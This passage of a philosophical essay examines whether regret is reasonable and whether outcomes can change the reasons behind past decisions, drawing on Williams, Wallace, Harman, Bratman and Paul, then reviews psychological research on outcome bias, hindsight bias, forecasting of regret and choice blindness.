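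In this version, the loss gives her a reason to stop whether or not she regrets it. But she could also learn from her regret how bad it is for her to lose £100. The original bet is worth taking unless the loss would be more than nine times as bad as the win would be good. If her misery makes her see that it is that bad, perhaps because she now can't pay the rent, she should refuse the next bet even from an honest bag. Millgram and Voerman could both count this as learning from a feeling.

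### Whether anyone should regret anything

Bittner (1992) argues in *Is It Reasonable to Regret Things One Did?* that such regret is never reasonable, even for people like David. David already has a hangover and has ruined his chances with his date. If he regrets the cocktail, he adds a second misery to the first. Bittner thinks a fully reasonable person would admit what she had done, attend to any harm she had caused and move on without being pained by it. She might even see her past more accurately, since regret can distort it. Spinoza argued similarly in Part IV, Proposition 54 of his *Ethics*, calling a person who repents "twice wretched". But he added that because people rarely live by reason, repentance does them more good than harm.

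McQueen replies to Bittner in a similar way. Regret hurts, so people who expect it take more care, and people who never felt it would worry less about making mistakes. He also doubts that someone who feels nothing about a wrong he has done can fully appreciate that it was wrong.

The first of these replies makes regret sound more practical than it often is. Bittner himself mentions people who feel terrible but do nothing about it. Lewis points out that fear and disgust also help people remember what to avoid, and he thinks regret moves people mainly to undo what they did. Someone who regrets having a new partner's name tattooed on his arm will first think about getting it removed, not about choosing his next one. A parent who spent too little time with her first child may do better with the second, but it is no less reasonable for her to regret how she treated the first.

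Whether regret is useful is also a separate question from whether it is accurate. Richardson calls an emotion fitting if it is accurate about its object, whether or not it is good to have. Grief adds pain to a bereavement, but that doesn't mean the bereaved are mistaken about their loss. So the argument from added misery shows at most that people would be better off without regret. McQueen's point about Sam's next dinner has the same limit. His better argument is that Sam made no mistake, so she would be wrong to blame herself for one.

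Bittner does have an argument that bears on accuracy. He thinks a person can truthfully say of something he did that he is "no longer in it". *The ‘constitutive thought’ of regret* replies with the case of someone who once did you a great injury and now tells you he doesn't regret it because he has moved on. You would hardly be satisfied, and if he had really changed, you would expect him to regret it more. This is a good reply when the injury was to someone else, but it is less effective for David, who harmed mainly himself and might sensibly laugh about it in a year.

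### Right decisions that leave something to regret

Other philosophers think McQueen allows too little regret. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend, and on the way you stop to help at a serious accident. You did the right thing, but your friend waited an hour. Some philosophers hold that when the duty to help outweighs the promise, the promise no longer binds you and you have nothing to regret.

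Fives (2024) sets out the argument for this in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*. Suppose you ought to meet your friend, as you promised, and also ought to help the victim. By the agglomeration principle, if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both. But you can't do both, and nobody ought to do what they can't do. One of the two original claims must therefore be false, and it must be the claim that you ought to meet your friend, because the promise is the weaker obligation.

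In "Ethical Consistency" (1965), Bernard Williams rejected the agglomeration principle, that if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both. You could have kept your promise to meet your friend, and you could have helped the victim, but you could not have done both, and Williams denied that you were ever required to. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, agrees with him about moral conflict but finds this solution too crude. If you ought to feed the cat and ought to water the plants, it does seem to follow that you ought to do both. Beirlaen would keep the principle provided that it respects the rule that "ought" implies "can", so that the promise and the rescue can both remain binding.

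This shows that an outweighed reason *can* still bind a person, but not that it does. Fives supplies the missing step by distinguishing reasons that are merely defeated from reasons that are also cancelled. If you lie to a killer who is looking for his victim, your usual reason not to lie is cancelled, and you have nothing to regret. But if you have to lie to someone who deserves the truth, your reason not to lie still binds you, even though a stronger one defeats it. Your friend's claim is also defeated but not cancelled, since your friend never released you from the promise.

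Williams's own example was Agamemnon, who sacrifices his daughter so that the Greek fleet can sail to Troy. But as Richardson notes, most people think Agamemnon chose wrongly, so the friend left waiting illustrates Williams's point better. Williams says that this kind of regret involves wishing that things had been otherwise, but not necessarily that one had acted otherwise. You wish there had been no accident, but you would stop again if there were another.

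Fives (2026), in *Regret for the Defeated Directive*, extends the argument to laws and orders from a legitimate authority. Such a directive excludes some of a person's other reasons, which means she is not supposed to act on them. A red light, for example, excludes a driver's own opinion about whether it is safe to cross. Fives argues that an excluded reason may still bind, and that no general rule prevents it from outweighing the directive if it is weighty enough. Even when outweighed, the directive still binds unless the conditions that brought it into force have gone. Someone who was right to disobey can therefore still rationally regret it.

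This is hard to believe of a driver who runs a red light to get a dying passenger to hospital and endangers nobody. She would probably feel only relief, and she doesn't seem to be missing anything. It is easier to believe of a nurse who disobeys an order to stay on her ward so that she can save a life elsewhere, leaving her own patients in pain until she returns. McIntyre (1996) discusses Thomas Hurka's proposal that people should divide their feelings between good things in proportion to their value. One could adapt this proposal to allow for the difference between the two cases, so that the driver would have something to regret, but very little.

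Williams's lorry driver, who hits a child through no fault of his own, is a different case because he overrode no reason he knew of. Williams thought we would have doubts about a driver who too readily stopped feeling regret. McQueen replies with a careful driver, Sarah, who may be horrified by such an accident but has nothing to reproach herself for and no reason to drive differently in future. Williams and McQueen partly mean different things by "regret". As *The ‘constitutive thought’ of regret* points out, a driver can think "if only I'd taken another road" without blaming himself, and that thought is not regret in McQueen's narrower sense. The two philosophers also disagree about whether Sarah may feel only what a shocked passer-by would feel. Williams thinks that if she did, she would be cutting herself off from something she had done.

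None of this suggests that an outcome can change earlier reasons. Your friend had a claim on you before the accident, and would have had it even if you had felt no regret. The lorry driver can regret his part in what happened and still think that he had good reason to be on the road. Williams and Fives disagree with McQueen about which decisions people may regret, but their arguments do not support the idea that regret changes the reasons people had when they decided.

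### The last decision and the next one

Much of the apparent conflict between these views disappears once Ruth separates the question of whether she was right to leave the school from the question of whether to stay at the company. Her boredom bears directly on whether to stay, since she now knows something about the work that she didn't know in the spring. McQueen accepts this. He thinks Kim's dissatisfaction is a reason for her to change careers, and he would let Sam resolve never to eat that dish again. Millgram and Voerman can treat Ruth's boredom as evidence about the job without supposing she was careless to take it.

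They need not disagree even if the dullness of the work was a reason against the job all along. McQueen accepts that a person can have reasons they could not have known about, and denies only that such reasons are grounds for regret. Ruth may have been wrong to move given all the facts and right to move given what she knew, as with the light switch that burns a neighbour. Hare (2011), in *Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter*, calls these the objective and subjective senses of "ought".

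But she may not know which reasons were available to her. Her regret might lead her to think back over the interview and remember that the manager avoided her questions about the daily work. She would then have found a real mistake that she might have missed if she had rejected the regret at once. Thinking back could also mislead her, because hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were.

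A harder disagreement concerns values that a person has but doesn't acknowledge. By McQueen's standard, Mr Stevens, the butler, seems justified in deciding to ignore Miss Kenton's hints, so he should resist his later regret. But if White is right about his heartbreak, Stevens was ignoring a value he already held. It is hard to say whether he could easily have been aware of that value, since he had tried not to notice it.

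Voerman's bus driver creates a worse problem. When he made black passengers give up their seats, he acted on values he accepted and may have known every relevant fact. The principle seems to imply that he should not regret it. McQueen could answer that the driver should feel guilt or remorse instead, because these feelings concern wrongs done to other people. But then the driver must have had a reason to leave the passengers alone, and a practical identity made up of the values he accepted at the time can't explain that reason. Voerman can explain it by what the driver would have wanted if he had been thinking clearly.

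## When an outcome changes what the agent cares about

If Voerman is right about the bus driver, the driver's later feelings showed him a reason he had had for years. Other decisions create the thing the person later cares about. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child, although she is too young to bring him up well and would have a better life if she waited. By her twenties she loves her son and can't wish that he had never existed.

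Some of the mother's reasons are new. She now has reason to buy her son school shoes and to be glad of him, which she couldn't have had before he existed. It is less clear whether these reasons bear on the decision she made at fourteen. McQueen's principle excludes reasons that arose only afterwards, but besides acquiring new reasons, the mother looks back at a decision she thinks was wrong and finds that she wouldn't undo it.

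### Affirming a decision without justifying it

In *Replies*, an answer to three critics of his book *The View from Here* (2013), Wallace agrees that the girl ought not to have conceived. He thinks the prudential and moral reasons against it were compelling. But she is now attached to her son, and Wallace thinks this kind of attachment commits her to affirming his existence without reservation. Her son would not have existed if she had waited, so she must affirm her decision too. Wallace uses the term "affirmation dynamic" for this tendency of affirmation to spread backwards from a loved person or project to whatever it depended on.

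When he compares regret to an intention, he means only what he calls all-in regret, a settled wish to have acted otherwise, which a person would act on if she could have the moment back. The mother can still have ordinary regrets, and it may pain her to remember how little she could give the boy when he was small. But someone who intends an end must also intend the necessary means, so she can't be fully committed to his existence and also intend, even hypothetically, to undo the one thing that led to it.

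Bernard Williams drew a bolder conclusion from a similar case. His Gauguin, loosely based on the painter, abandons his family in Paris to work in the South Seas, without knowing whether he will succeed. If he becomes a great artist, he will look back on his decision as someone whose life is his art, so he won't be able to regret it fundamentally. Williams thought this would justify the decision after the event. If so, an outcome could change whether a person had been right to act.

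Wallace thinks Williams went wrong at this last step. Gauguin's inability to regret leaving shows what he is attached to now. The young mother can't regret her decision either, but hardly anyone concludes she was right to make it. Wallace's reply is convincing because the success that keeps Gauguin from regretting his decision did nothing for the family he left behind. He can be thankful that he left and still judge that, given what he knew then, he ought to have stayed.

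Wallace's own position, however, has a consequence that is hard to accept. Lenman, in *La Révolution est un bloc*, begins with the two world wars. They were terrible, but they moved huge numbers of young adults around, which affected who met and who had children together. Many people now alive would not exist without them. If the affirmation dynamic has no stopping point, anyone who loves such a person is committed to affirming the wars. Thomas Nagel, reviewing *The View from Here* in the London Review of Books, called the book "occasionally outrageous", and Wallace thinks that is fair. He accepts the conclusion because he can't see how to avoid it while keeping what seems obvious about the mother.

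Lenman objects that the girl could have had the same son later if a doctor had frozen the embryo and implanted it after ten years, so she can affirm the boy and deplore the timing. Wallace agrees that she can wish for that, but says she can also ask what would actually have happened if she had decided not to conceive. Realistically, there would have been no frozen embryo and no son. Jules Holroyd doubts that regret can resemble an intention when it concerns an event, such as a tsunami, that the person could never have prevented. The same doubt would apply to affirming a war. Wallace answers that people can still ask what they would do if they had the power.

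The simplest way out is to decline to answer the question. Lenman and Jones (2017), in *Regret and Affirmation*, both hold that the mother can love her son and devote herself to him without deciding whether his conception should have taken place. Wallace replies that someone who never took a stand on such things would merely appreciate the people in her life, as one appreciates works of art, without being properly invested in them. This seems too strong. A man whose parents met in a refugee camp may have no settled view about whether he would undo the war, and that would not make his love for his children deficient. Even if Wallace is right that love commits people to affirming its causes, he doesn't think love justifies them.

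### From "I'll be glad" to "I should"

Suppose the girl knows in advance that if she has a child she will love him and be glad she had him, and she concludes that she should go ahead. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks what is wrong with this inference, given that people reason this way all the time with good results. For example, Harman was once deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She decided to work because she realised she would be glad of it the next day, which seems a sensible way to decide.

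To find the difference, Harman fills in the missing steps. In the girl's case, the full argument is:

1. If I have a child now, I will later be glad that I did, and my gladness will be reasonable and won't come from misleading evidence.
2. If I can expect to have a reasonable preference later, when I will be no worse placed to know the facts or to judge what is good, I should have that preference now.
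3. So I should now prefer to have a child.
4. So I should have a child.

Strictly, this argument applies to a girl who has already decided and wants to justify her choice, since a girl who hasn't decided can't predict what she will prefer. Being glad here means preferring what happened to what would have happened instead, and need not involve feeling happy. The conditions in the first premise exclude, for example, a drug that would lead her to ruin her life while making her pleased with every step.

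Harman defends the first premise against the natural objection that the mother's love may have warped her judgement, and that she ought to prefer whichever life would have been better. Harman argues that the mother can reasonably prefer the life that contains this child without being mistaken about anything. She can still admit that things would have gone better overall if she had waited, and that she would have loved a later child just as much.

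Harman therefore rejects the second premise, which she calls Reflection for Desires. It looks plausible because a similar principle does for beliefs. If you know that by tomorrow you will have good reason to think the bridge is closed, you should think so today. We want our beliefs to be true, and the truth about the bridge stays the same while you are finding it out. But what a person may reasonably prefer depends partly on whom she loves, which can change. At fourteen the girl doesn't yet love her son, so the preference that will be reasonable for her at twenty-four is not reasonable yet, and steps 3 and 4 don't follow.

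If the girl waits, she will have a different child in her twenties, whom Harman calls Tommy. She will love Tommy and be glad she waited. The same reasoning therefore supports both having a child now and waiting. Harman thinks this shows that the reasoning fails, but not why. Harman also rejects the weaker conclusion that either choice is reasonable if the girl will be glad either way, because waiting would be so much better for her and an ordinary fourteen-year-old can see this.

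Comparing how glad the agent would be after each choice doesn't help either. In a note, Harman describes Mary, who has four children and is only just coping. A fifth would leave all of them considerably worse off. If Mary has the child anyway, she will find the thought of life without it unbearable, but if she doesn't, she will be mildly glad to have been sensible. She would be much gladder after the worse choice, because people rarely feel as strongly about having been prudent as they do about someone they love.

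Harman applies the same reasoning to parents who must decide whether to give a deaf baby a cochlear implant. The parents of a deaf adult may reasonably be glad that their son has the character that deafness helped to form. The parents of a baby can't appeal to that, because nobody with that character exists yet. Harman also believes that the parents should prefer the implant, since she thinks deafness closes off more than deaf culture makes up for. She acknowledges that this view is controversial, and some deaf advocates strongly reject it. But her criticism of the argument doesn't depend on it. The parents of the deaf adult would be reasonable to be glad whether or not it is worse to be deaf, so their gladness can't settle whether it is.

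Working on the paper is different because it would make things go better for Harman, which explains both why she would be glad of it and why she should do it. Her gladness is a sign of a reason she already has, whereas the girl's would come from a love that her decision would produce. Harman concludes that expected gladness is usually good evidence that one should do something, but that certain facts cancel this evidence, such as that the gladness would come from attachment to someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

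The girl's future reason to look after a child doesn't bear on whether she should have one, because she would have that reason only if she had a child. Future reasons can still count in other cases. Parfit held that they have authority in the present, and Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, accepts that they sometimes do. If the girl were already expecting a baby, her future reason to look after it would give her a reason to start saving now.

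### Resolutions and anticipated regret

Michael Bratman gives expected feelings a larger role in decisions. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman, 2005), he imagines that you like to work after dinner and so have a policy of drinking only one glass of wine. At dinner, you come to value a second glass more than going without, just this once. You still remember your work, and you still prefer having one glass every night to having two. Bratman asks how it could be rational to refuse the wine when you would rather drink it at that moment. Refusing merely because you have a policy would be what he calls "policy worship".

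Bratman's answer is that you will regret drinking the second glass and will be glad if you refuse it. People who make plans normally identify with how they will see things later, and this gives them grounds to discount what they want at dinner. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) describes this later viewpoint as "twice-future" because it belongs to the person who looks back on both making the plan and having to carry it out. Under Bratman's requirement, which philosophers call the no-regret condition, a plan to resist temptation passes if you would regret abandoning it and would not regret keeping it.

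Bratman's second argument concerns what he calls agential authority. Your policy organises your life over many evenings, while your preference for this glass guides only the next few minutes, so the policy better represents where you stand. According to Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, Bratman first defended the no-regret condition by pointing to the practical benefits of stable intentions, and later used agential authority to support the condition itself.

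Bratman uses anticipated regret to decide which of two conflicting preferences should guide you, not as another reason to weigh against the wine. He can therefore accept that the regret adds little to the reasons for refusing it. You will regret the wine because it spoiled your work, and the spoiled work was already a reason to refuse. You shouldn't count that loss again as something to regret, although the unpleasantness of regret is a small extra reason to refuse. White mentions Dan Moller, who argues that anticipated feelings such as regret should carry little weight in deciding what to do.

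This works for the wine because drinking it doesn't change what you care about. Suppose the fourteen-year-old has resolved to finish school before she has children, and is then tempted to have a baby. If she gives in, she won't regret it in the relevant sense, because she will love the child. Her resolution therefore fails the first half of the no-regret condition, though she should keep it. Bratman could still defend the resolution by pointing to its place in her wider plans, but not by appealing to regret.

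Harman considers a principle much like the no-regret condition: if you would reasonably be glad to have done something, and would reasonably regret not having done it, you should do it. Her examples don't refute this principle, since the people in them would be glad either way. She suspects it could still fail if some experiences make people reasonably regret even the best choice, but she can't find a clear case. A person who was tortured might reasonably wish she had avoided it, but if she accepted the torture to save her child's life, it is hard to believe she would wish she hadn't.

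Doucet (2016), in *What is the link between regret and weakness of will*, objects to the idea that regret distinguishes weakness of will from a change of mind. Most recent accounts assume that people who give in to temptation typically regret it. Doucet draws on research into how people assess themselves to argue that they often need not. Someone might give in to a second drink every night and decide each morning that she had earned it. Her lack of regret doesn't turn this into a change of mind.

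The objection is serious if the no-regret condition is meant to define weakness of will. It is less serious for Bratman's claim about when it is rational to hold out, because he can allow that there might be other reasons to keep a plan. Still, the better this drinker is at making excuses, the less support she will get from expected regret. Bratman could count only the regret she would feel if she judged herself honestly, but she would then need a way to tell an honest judgement from an excuse, and her feelings can't provide one.

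The other half of the condition depends on when she looks back. Keinan and Kivetz propose in *Repenting Hyperopia* that people regret resisting temptation more as time passes. Someone may be pleased in the morning that she refused the wine, and think twenty years later that she spent too many evenings working instead of seeing friends. The condition as stated doesn't specify which of these feelings to use.

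### When either choice would satisfy

The girl at least has good independent grounds for waiting. L. A. Paul is interested in choices where people lack such grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that a person who has a transformative experience learns what something is like, which she couldn't have learned without going through it, and that her core preferences or aims also change. Falling in love for the first time is an example.

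In the talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of well-treated farm animals. You can't tell what it would be like. Your friends and relatives have all done it, and they tell you it is wonderful. But they are judging as vampires, and beforehand they might have been appalled by the idea. If you stay human, you may be just as content with that.

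A calculation like Carol's shows how little you can learn from new vampires' enthusiasm. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that you would be better off as a vampire, and that 98% of new vampires are glad they changed, whether or not it was good for them. Out of 1,000 people like you, 490 would be glad and better off, and 490 would be glad and no better off. Hearing that one friend is glad, or a hundred, therefore leaves your estimate at 50%. If only 60% of those who were no better off were glad, one friend's gladness would raise your estimate to about 62%. So you would need to know how often people are glad of a change that didn't make them better off, which the vampires can't easily tell you.

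Paul applies this to parenthood in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, arguing that people who decide whether to have a child based on what they think it would be like are not choosing rationally. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) find a related problem in law and policy, where officials may judge whether a choice makes people better off by asking what those people think. For some life-changing decisions, this test has no single answer, because people might be happy with whichever option they chose. Paul and Sunstein leave open whether facts about welfare could decide between the options, although the two lives may be hard to compare.

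There are two main replies to Paul. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that a person can often estimate how much she would like a new experience from its resemblance to others she has had. Someone who has looked after a baby nephew for a month, for example, knows something about parenthood, though not everything. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that it is possible to imagine pregnancy and parenthood beforehand, and that even if it weren't, a woman could rely on what other people tell her about their value.

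Harman sees that her earlier argument raises a problem for this. Parents are glad their children exist and may treat this as proof that having children was a good decision. Asking them different questions can reduce the problem. A father who says he would never wish his daughter away has told you very little, because almost any father would say so. If he tells you how much he sleeps, whether he still sees his friends and what he has given up, you can learn something about his life that doesn't depend on his love for her. But you will still have to decide how much those things matter, and parenthood might change your mind about that too.

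### Whether the reason was there before

Both sides can therefore agree that the young mother has new reasons and that she decided badly. The harder disagreement is about what a later feeling responds to. It may respond to a reason the person already had when she decided, as Voerman thinks the thief's guilt does, or to a reason the outcome created, as the mother's gladness does. Suppose that Ruth stays at the drug company and after five years is glad she did. Perhaps the work suited her from the start and she only needed time to get good at it. Or perhaps she has come to care about new medicines and her colleagues. She would say "I'm glad I stayed" in either case, but only in the first would her gladness show that she had a reason to stay five years earlier and hadn't recognised it.

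It would help to know whether what the agent is responding to existed, or was bound to exist, whatever she chose. The laboratory work was tedious before Ruth arrived, so her early boredom could be evidence of that, whereas the mother's son did not exist before she conceived. It would also help to know how Ruth would feel if she had gone back to teaching. If she would be just as glad of that, her gladness about staying is mostly a result of having stayed.

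An agent's earlier behaviour is also evidence of what she cared about before the outcome. On White's reading, the butler Mr Stevens cared about Miss Kenton long before his heart broke. That reading would be stronger if he had made excuses to see her while insisting that she was only a colleague. If he had been indifferent to her for years and begun to remember her fondly only in lonely old age, his regret would seem to come from a new attachment.

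One can also ask what advice the person would give. The mother wouldn't trade her son for anything, but she would probably tell another fourteen-year-old to wait. Her gladness is about one particular boy, so it gives her no reason to recommend having a child so young. Ruth's boredom, however, might lead her to warn a fellow teacher with similar tastes.

Advice is a poor guide when the outcome has changed the adviser's standards. Harman imagines joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She likes her tendency to challenge authority and doesn't mind being a bit lazy, but she knows that the army would make her tough and respectful, and that she would then value those traits. Afterwards she might recommend the Reserves to everybody, as the vampires recommend being a vampire. A better test is whether she would have welcomed the change before she joined, if she had understood it accurately. If she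 had always been ashamed of her laziness, her later satisfaction would reflect a reason she already had, whereas if she came to care about toughness only through the training, the training created the reason.

This test is hardest to apply to the experiences Paul describes, because they teach people something and change them at the same time. Nobody can find out what a woman would have thought of parenthood if she had known exactly what it was like but had not yet become a parent. Even Michelle may have grown fond of one tree while she looked after it. If she took the same pleasure in reviving other people's plants, fondness for the first tree would not explain it. But on a desire-based account, her reason to care for plants would still have begun only when she developed a taste for it. A value-based account allows that she had that reason before the tree fell ill.

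## How far human feelings about outcomes can be trusted

If Ruth is glad after five years that she stayed at the drug company, she may be responding to the work itself, or she may have come to like it because she stayed. Psychologists have run experiments that help to tell such cases apart. Many of the errors they have found are in judgements about a decision, such as "I chose badly". If she is bored instead, she is responding to the work itself, and she could be right that it is dull even if she is wrong about how well she chose.

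### Blaming the decision for the result

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students 15 short descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students read one version in which the operation succeeded and another, several cases away, in which the man died. They rated the thinking behind the decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

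The physician's decision received an average rating of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs, the average difference was 0.70. The experimenters asked the last eight students whether the outcome ought to count. Seven said it should not, but they also gave higher ratings after good outcomes.

Psychologists call this outcome bias. It is an error only if the judge already knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. A player who loses at a stall may learn that the bag is crooked, but the man's death gave no reason to revise the 8% figure. In a clearer test, Baron and Hershey asked 40 students to rate decisions about bets settled by a fair roulette wheel, on a scale from 30 to −30. A man who turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300 got an average rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200, his average was 15.1 when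 the bet would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won, even though he had not placed the bet.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference about 1.1 times the typical spread of the ratings. When the patient made the decision himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90.

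However, most of these participants thought that the outcome *should* count. When Aiyer and colleagues asked them, the average answer in every group was above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 44 people said that it probably or definitely should not count, and they showed the bias too. So most of the online participants didn't accept the rule that outcomes shouldn't count, unlike the students in 1988, who mostly accepted it but broke it.

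These results support McQueen's warning about regret. If people rate a stranger's decision lower because it turned out badly, Ruth may well do the same to her own. This is a guess, since Baron and Hershey did not test how people judge their own decisions, though they suspected the same bias. The results count much less against Millgram's view that pleasure and displeasure are evidence of what is desirable, because the students were right that dying is worse than recovering and went wrong only in holding the death against the physician.

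### What seemed likely at the time

McQueen's principle also requires people to work out what they could have known when they decided. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, reprinted from 1975) tested how well about 370 students in Israel could do this. Some read a passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and estimated the chance of each of four outcomes. On average, they gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory. Others read the same passage with a final sentence saying that the British had won, and they put the chance at 57.2%.

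That was his largest effect. He also told other groups that the war had ended differently, and he used three other events. In all 24 comparisons, people who believed that an outcome had happened rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a second experiment, he told 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the average difference was still 9.2 points.

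People also misremember their own predictions. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events. Weeks or months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not.

On average, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds that Fischhoff's students gave it. If that applied to Ruth, and she had thought there was a 25% chance that the new job would bore her, she would now think it had been about 40%. She might then blame herself for ignoring a warning that she never had. Fischhoff describes such a person as adding "the insult of regret" to the original injury.

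Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) reports a successful replication with 890 people. According to *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, the average effect was 0.60 times the typical spread of the answers. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, though an exploratory analysis pooling all the comparisons gave an effect of 0.12. FORRT lists a second failure, by Pinto (2024), but that study also looked at depressive symptoms and describes its result in nearly the same words, so it may be an earlier report of the Brazilian one. Many other studies have found hindsight bias with different methods. The bias seems likely to be real but to vary a good deal in size, so the 40% for Ruth is only an illustration.

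### Regret that people expect

Bratman thinks that expected regret can make it rational to refuse a second glass of wine, and Emily, the chemistry student, stayed in her doctorate partly because she expected to regret leaving. Gilbert and colleagues (2004), in *Looking forward to looking backward*, tested predictions of this kind. They asked subway riders how they would feel if they missed a train narrowly or by a wide margin, and compared the answers with the feelings of people who had missed one. Riders expected a narrow miss to cause much more regret and self-blame than a wide one, but people who had narrowly missed their train reported no more regret than those who had missed it by a wide margin. Students also overestimated how much more regret a narrow loss in a contest would cause than a clear one.

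The researchers think this happens because people are very good at avoiding self-blame and don't realise how good they are. A rider may expect to be angry with herself if she misses a train because she stopped to buy a newspaper, but when it happens she blames the ticket machine.

People overestimate their future regret in some cases but not others. In the first of two studies in *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, people who had made fairly high offers in a negotiation and unexpectedly failed felt less regret than they had predicted. In the second, students who got better marks than they had expected rejoiced less than they had predicted, and slightly underestimated their regret.

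This need not be much of a problem for Bratman. He asks only whether a person would regret drinking the wine, and she can be right that she would even if she overestimates how strongly. It matters more for someone like Emily, who gives up something she may want because she expects to feel terrible.

If people excuse themselves easily, an absence of regret is also less reassuring. Suppose regret is half as common as Carol assumed, after both good and bad moves. If she felt lasting regret, she would still be about 47% sure that the new job was better, but if she felt none, she would be only 77% sure instead of 89%.

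Regret also depends on how people imagine the option they turned down. In the experiments in *The One That Got Away*, participants were more likely to feel regret when they did not find out what the other option would have given them. The paper's explanation is that people choosing among many uncertain options tend to overestimate the one they almost chose. Kim, the banker who wishes she had joined an environmental organisation at 18, has never experienced the tedious parts of working there. Ruth is in a better position to judge because she knows what working at the school was like.

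### Liking what one chose

Suppose Ruth's feelings are favourable and she can explain them in detail. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, give a reason to be careful with such explanations. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had not picked, and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only about 13% of these swaps at the time. On the rest, they usually explained a choice they had not made. One participant said he liked earrings, though the woman he had actually picked wore none.

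The researchers call this choice blindness. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), they also found it with tastes. They asked 180 supermarket shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas, secretly switched the two, and offered another taste. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches.

Millgram thinks that Michelle learned something when she came to care about reviving plants, partly because she could give reasons for caring. These experiments weaken that argument, because people can readily give reasons for a preference they did not have. But her thrill at the tree's recovery did not depend on her explanation of it. She also spent much longer on the tree than the few seconds people spend looking at a photograph before they may fail to notice that it has been switched.

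A related worry is that choosing something makes people like it more. In 1956, Jack Brehm asked 225 women students to rate eight household products, such as a toaster and a desk lamp. He let each student choose one of two products to keep, then asked for new ratings. On average, they rated the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower, especially when their first ratings of the two had been close. For decades, psychologists took this as evidence that people talk themselves into being happy with what they chose.

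Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that the ratings can move apart even if nobody's liking changes. Suppose a woman would rate the toaster 7 and the lamp 5 on average, but her answers vary a little from day to day. The first time, she happens to rate both 6. She will probably choose the toaster, because she likes it more, and her second ratings will probably be closer to 7 and 5. The toaster seems to have gained a point and the lamp to have lost one, but her choice only revealed which she already preferred.

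Chen and Risen proved this mathematically and then tested it by having some people rate all the options twice before choosing. Their ratings of the options they later chose and rejected still moved apart, and the choice could not have caused this because they had not made it yet.

Better-designed experiments suggest that choosing somewhat changes what people like, though Brehm's does not show this. Sharot and colleagues (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, told people they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed too quickly to see. No destinations had appeared, so the choices could not reveal existing preferences. People still raised their ratings of the places they believed they had chosen, but not when a computer chose for them. Enisman and colleagues (2021) pooled about 40 studies that avoid the problem with Brehm's design and estimated a moderate effect, about 0.4 times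 the typical spread of the ratings.

These findings suggest another reason people might be glad whichever option they took, as in Harman's and Paul's cases. Ruth may be a little gladder that she stayed simply because staying was her choice. The effect is probably too small to explain five happy years at the company, but it could explain a mild preference between two similar jobs.

### People who do not feel regret

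Camille and colleagues (2004), in *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret*, studied people who seem unable to feel regret. Five patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the brain just above the eyes, and 18 healthy people chose repeatedly between two wheels of fortune with marked odds, and rated how they felt after each spin. Sometimes they also saw what they would have won on the other wheel. Healthy participants felt worse about winning 50 points if they would have won 200 on the other wheel. They also began making choices that avoided such regret.

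The patients were pleased when they won and unhappy when they lost, but the result of the other wheel did not affect how they felt. They reported no regret and did not learn to avoid it. This gives some support to Voerman's claim that feelings about results help people correct their conduct, and to McQueen's reply to Bittner that people who never felt regret would take less care.

The experiment doesn't show that people learn the right thing from regret. The odds were visible on both wheels, so the last result gave participants no reason to change their expectations for the next spin. The comparison that made healthy participants feel regret also led Baron and Hershey's students to give a man a lower rating for taking a certain $200. Because everyone was trying to win points, the game could not test whether regret helps people learn which goals are worth having.

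It is also unclear whether feeling regret makes people choose well. In *What Might Have Been?*, Levens and colleagues (2014) gave similar choices to patients with damage in one of two neighbouring brain areas. Patients with damage near the middle of the brain reported regret but chose badly, while those with damage further to the side chose well but reported no regret. Groups of brain-damaged patients are usually small, so none of these results is very secure, but together they suggest that people can feel regret without learning from it and choose well without feeling it.

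### Regret over things not done

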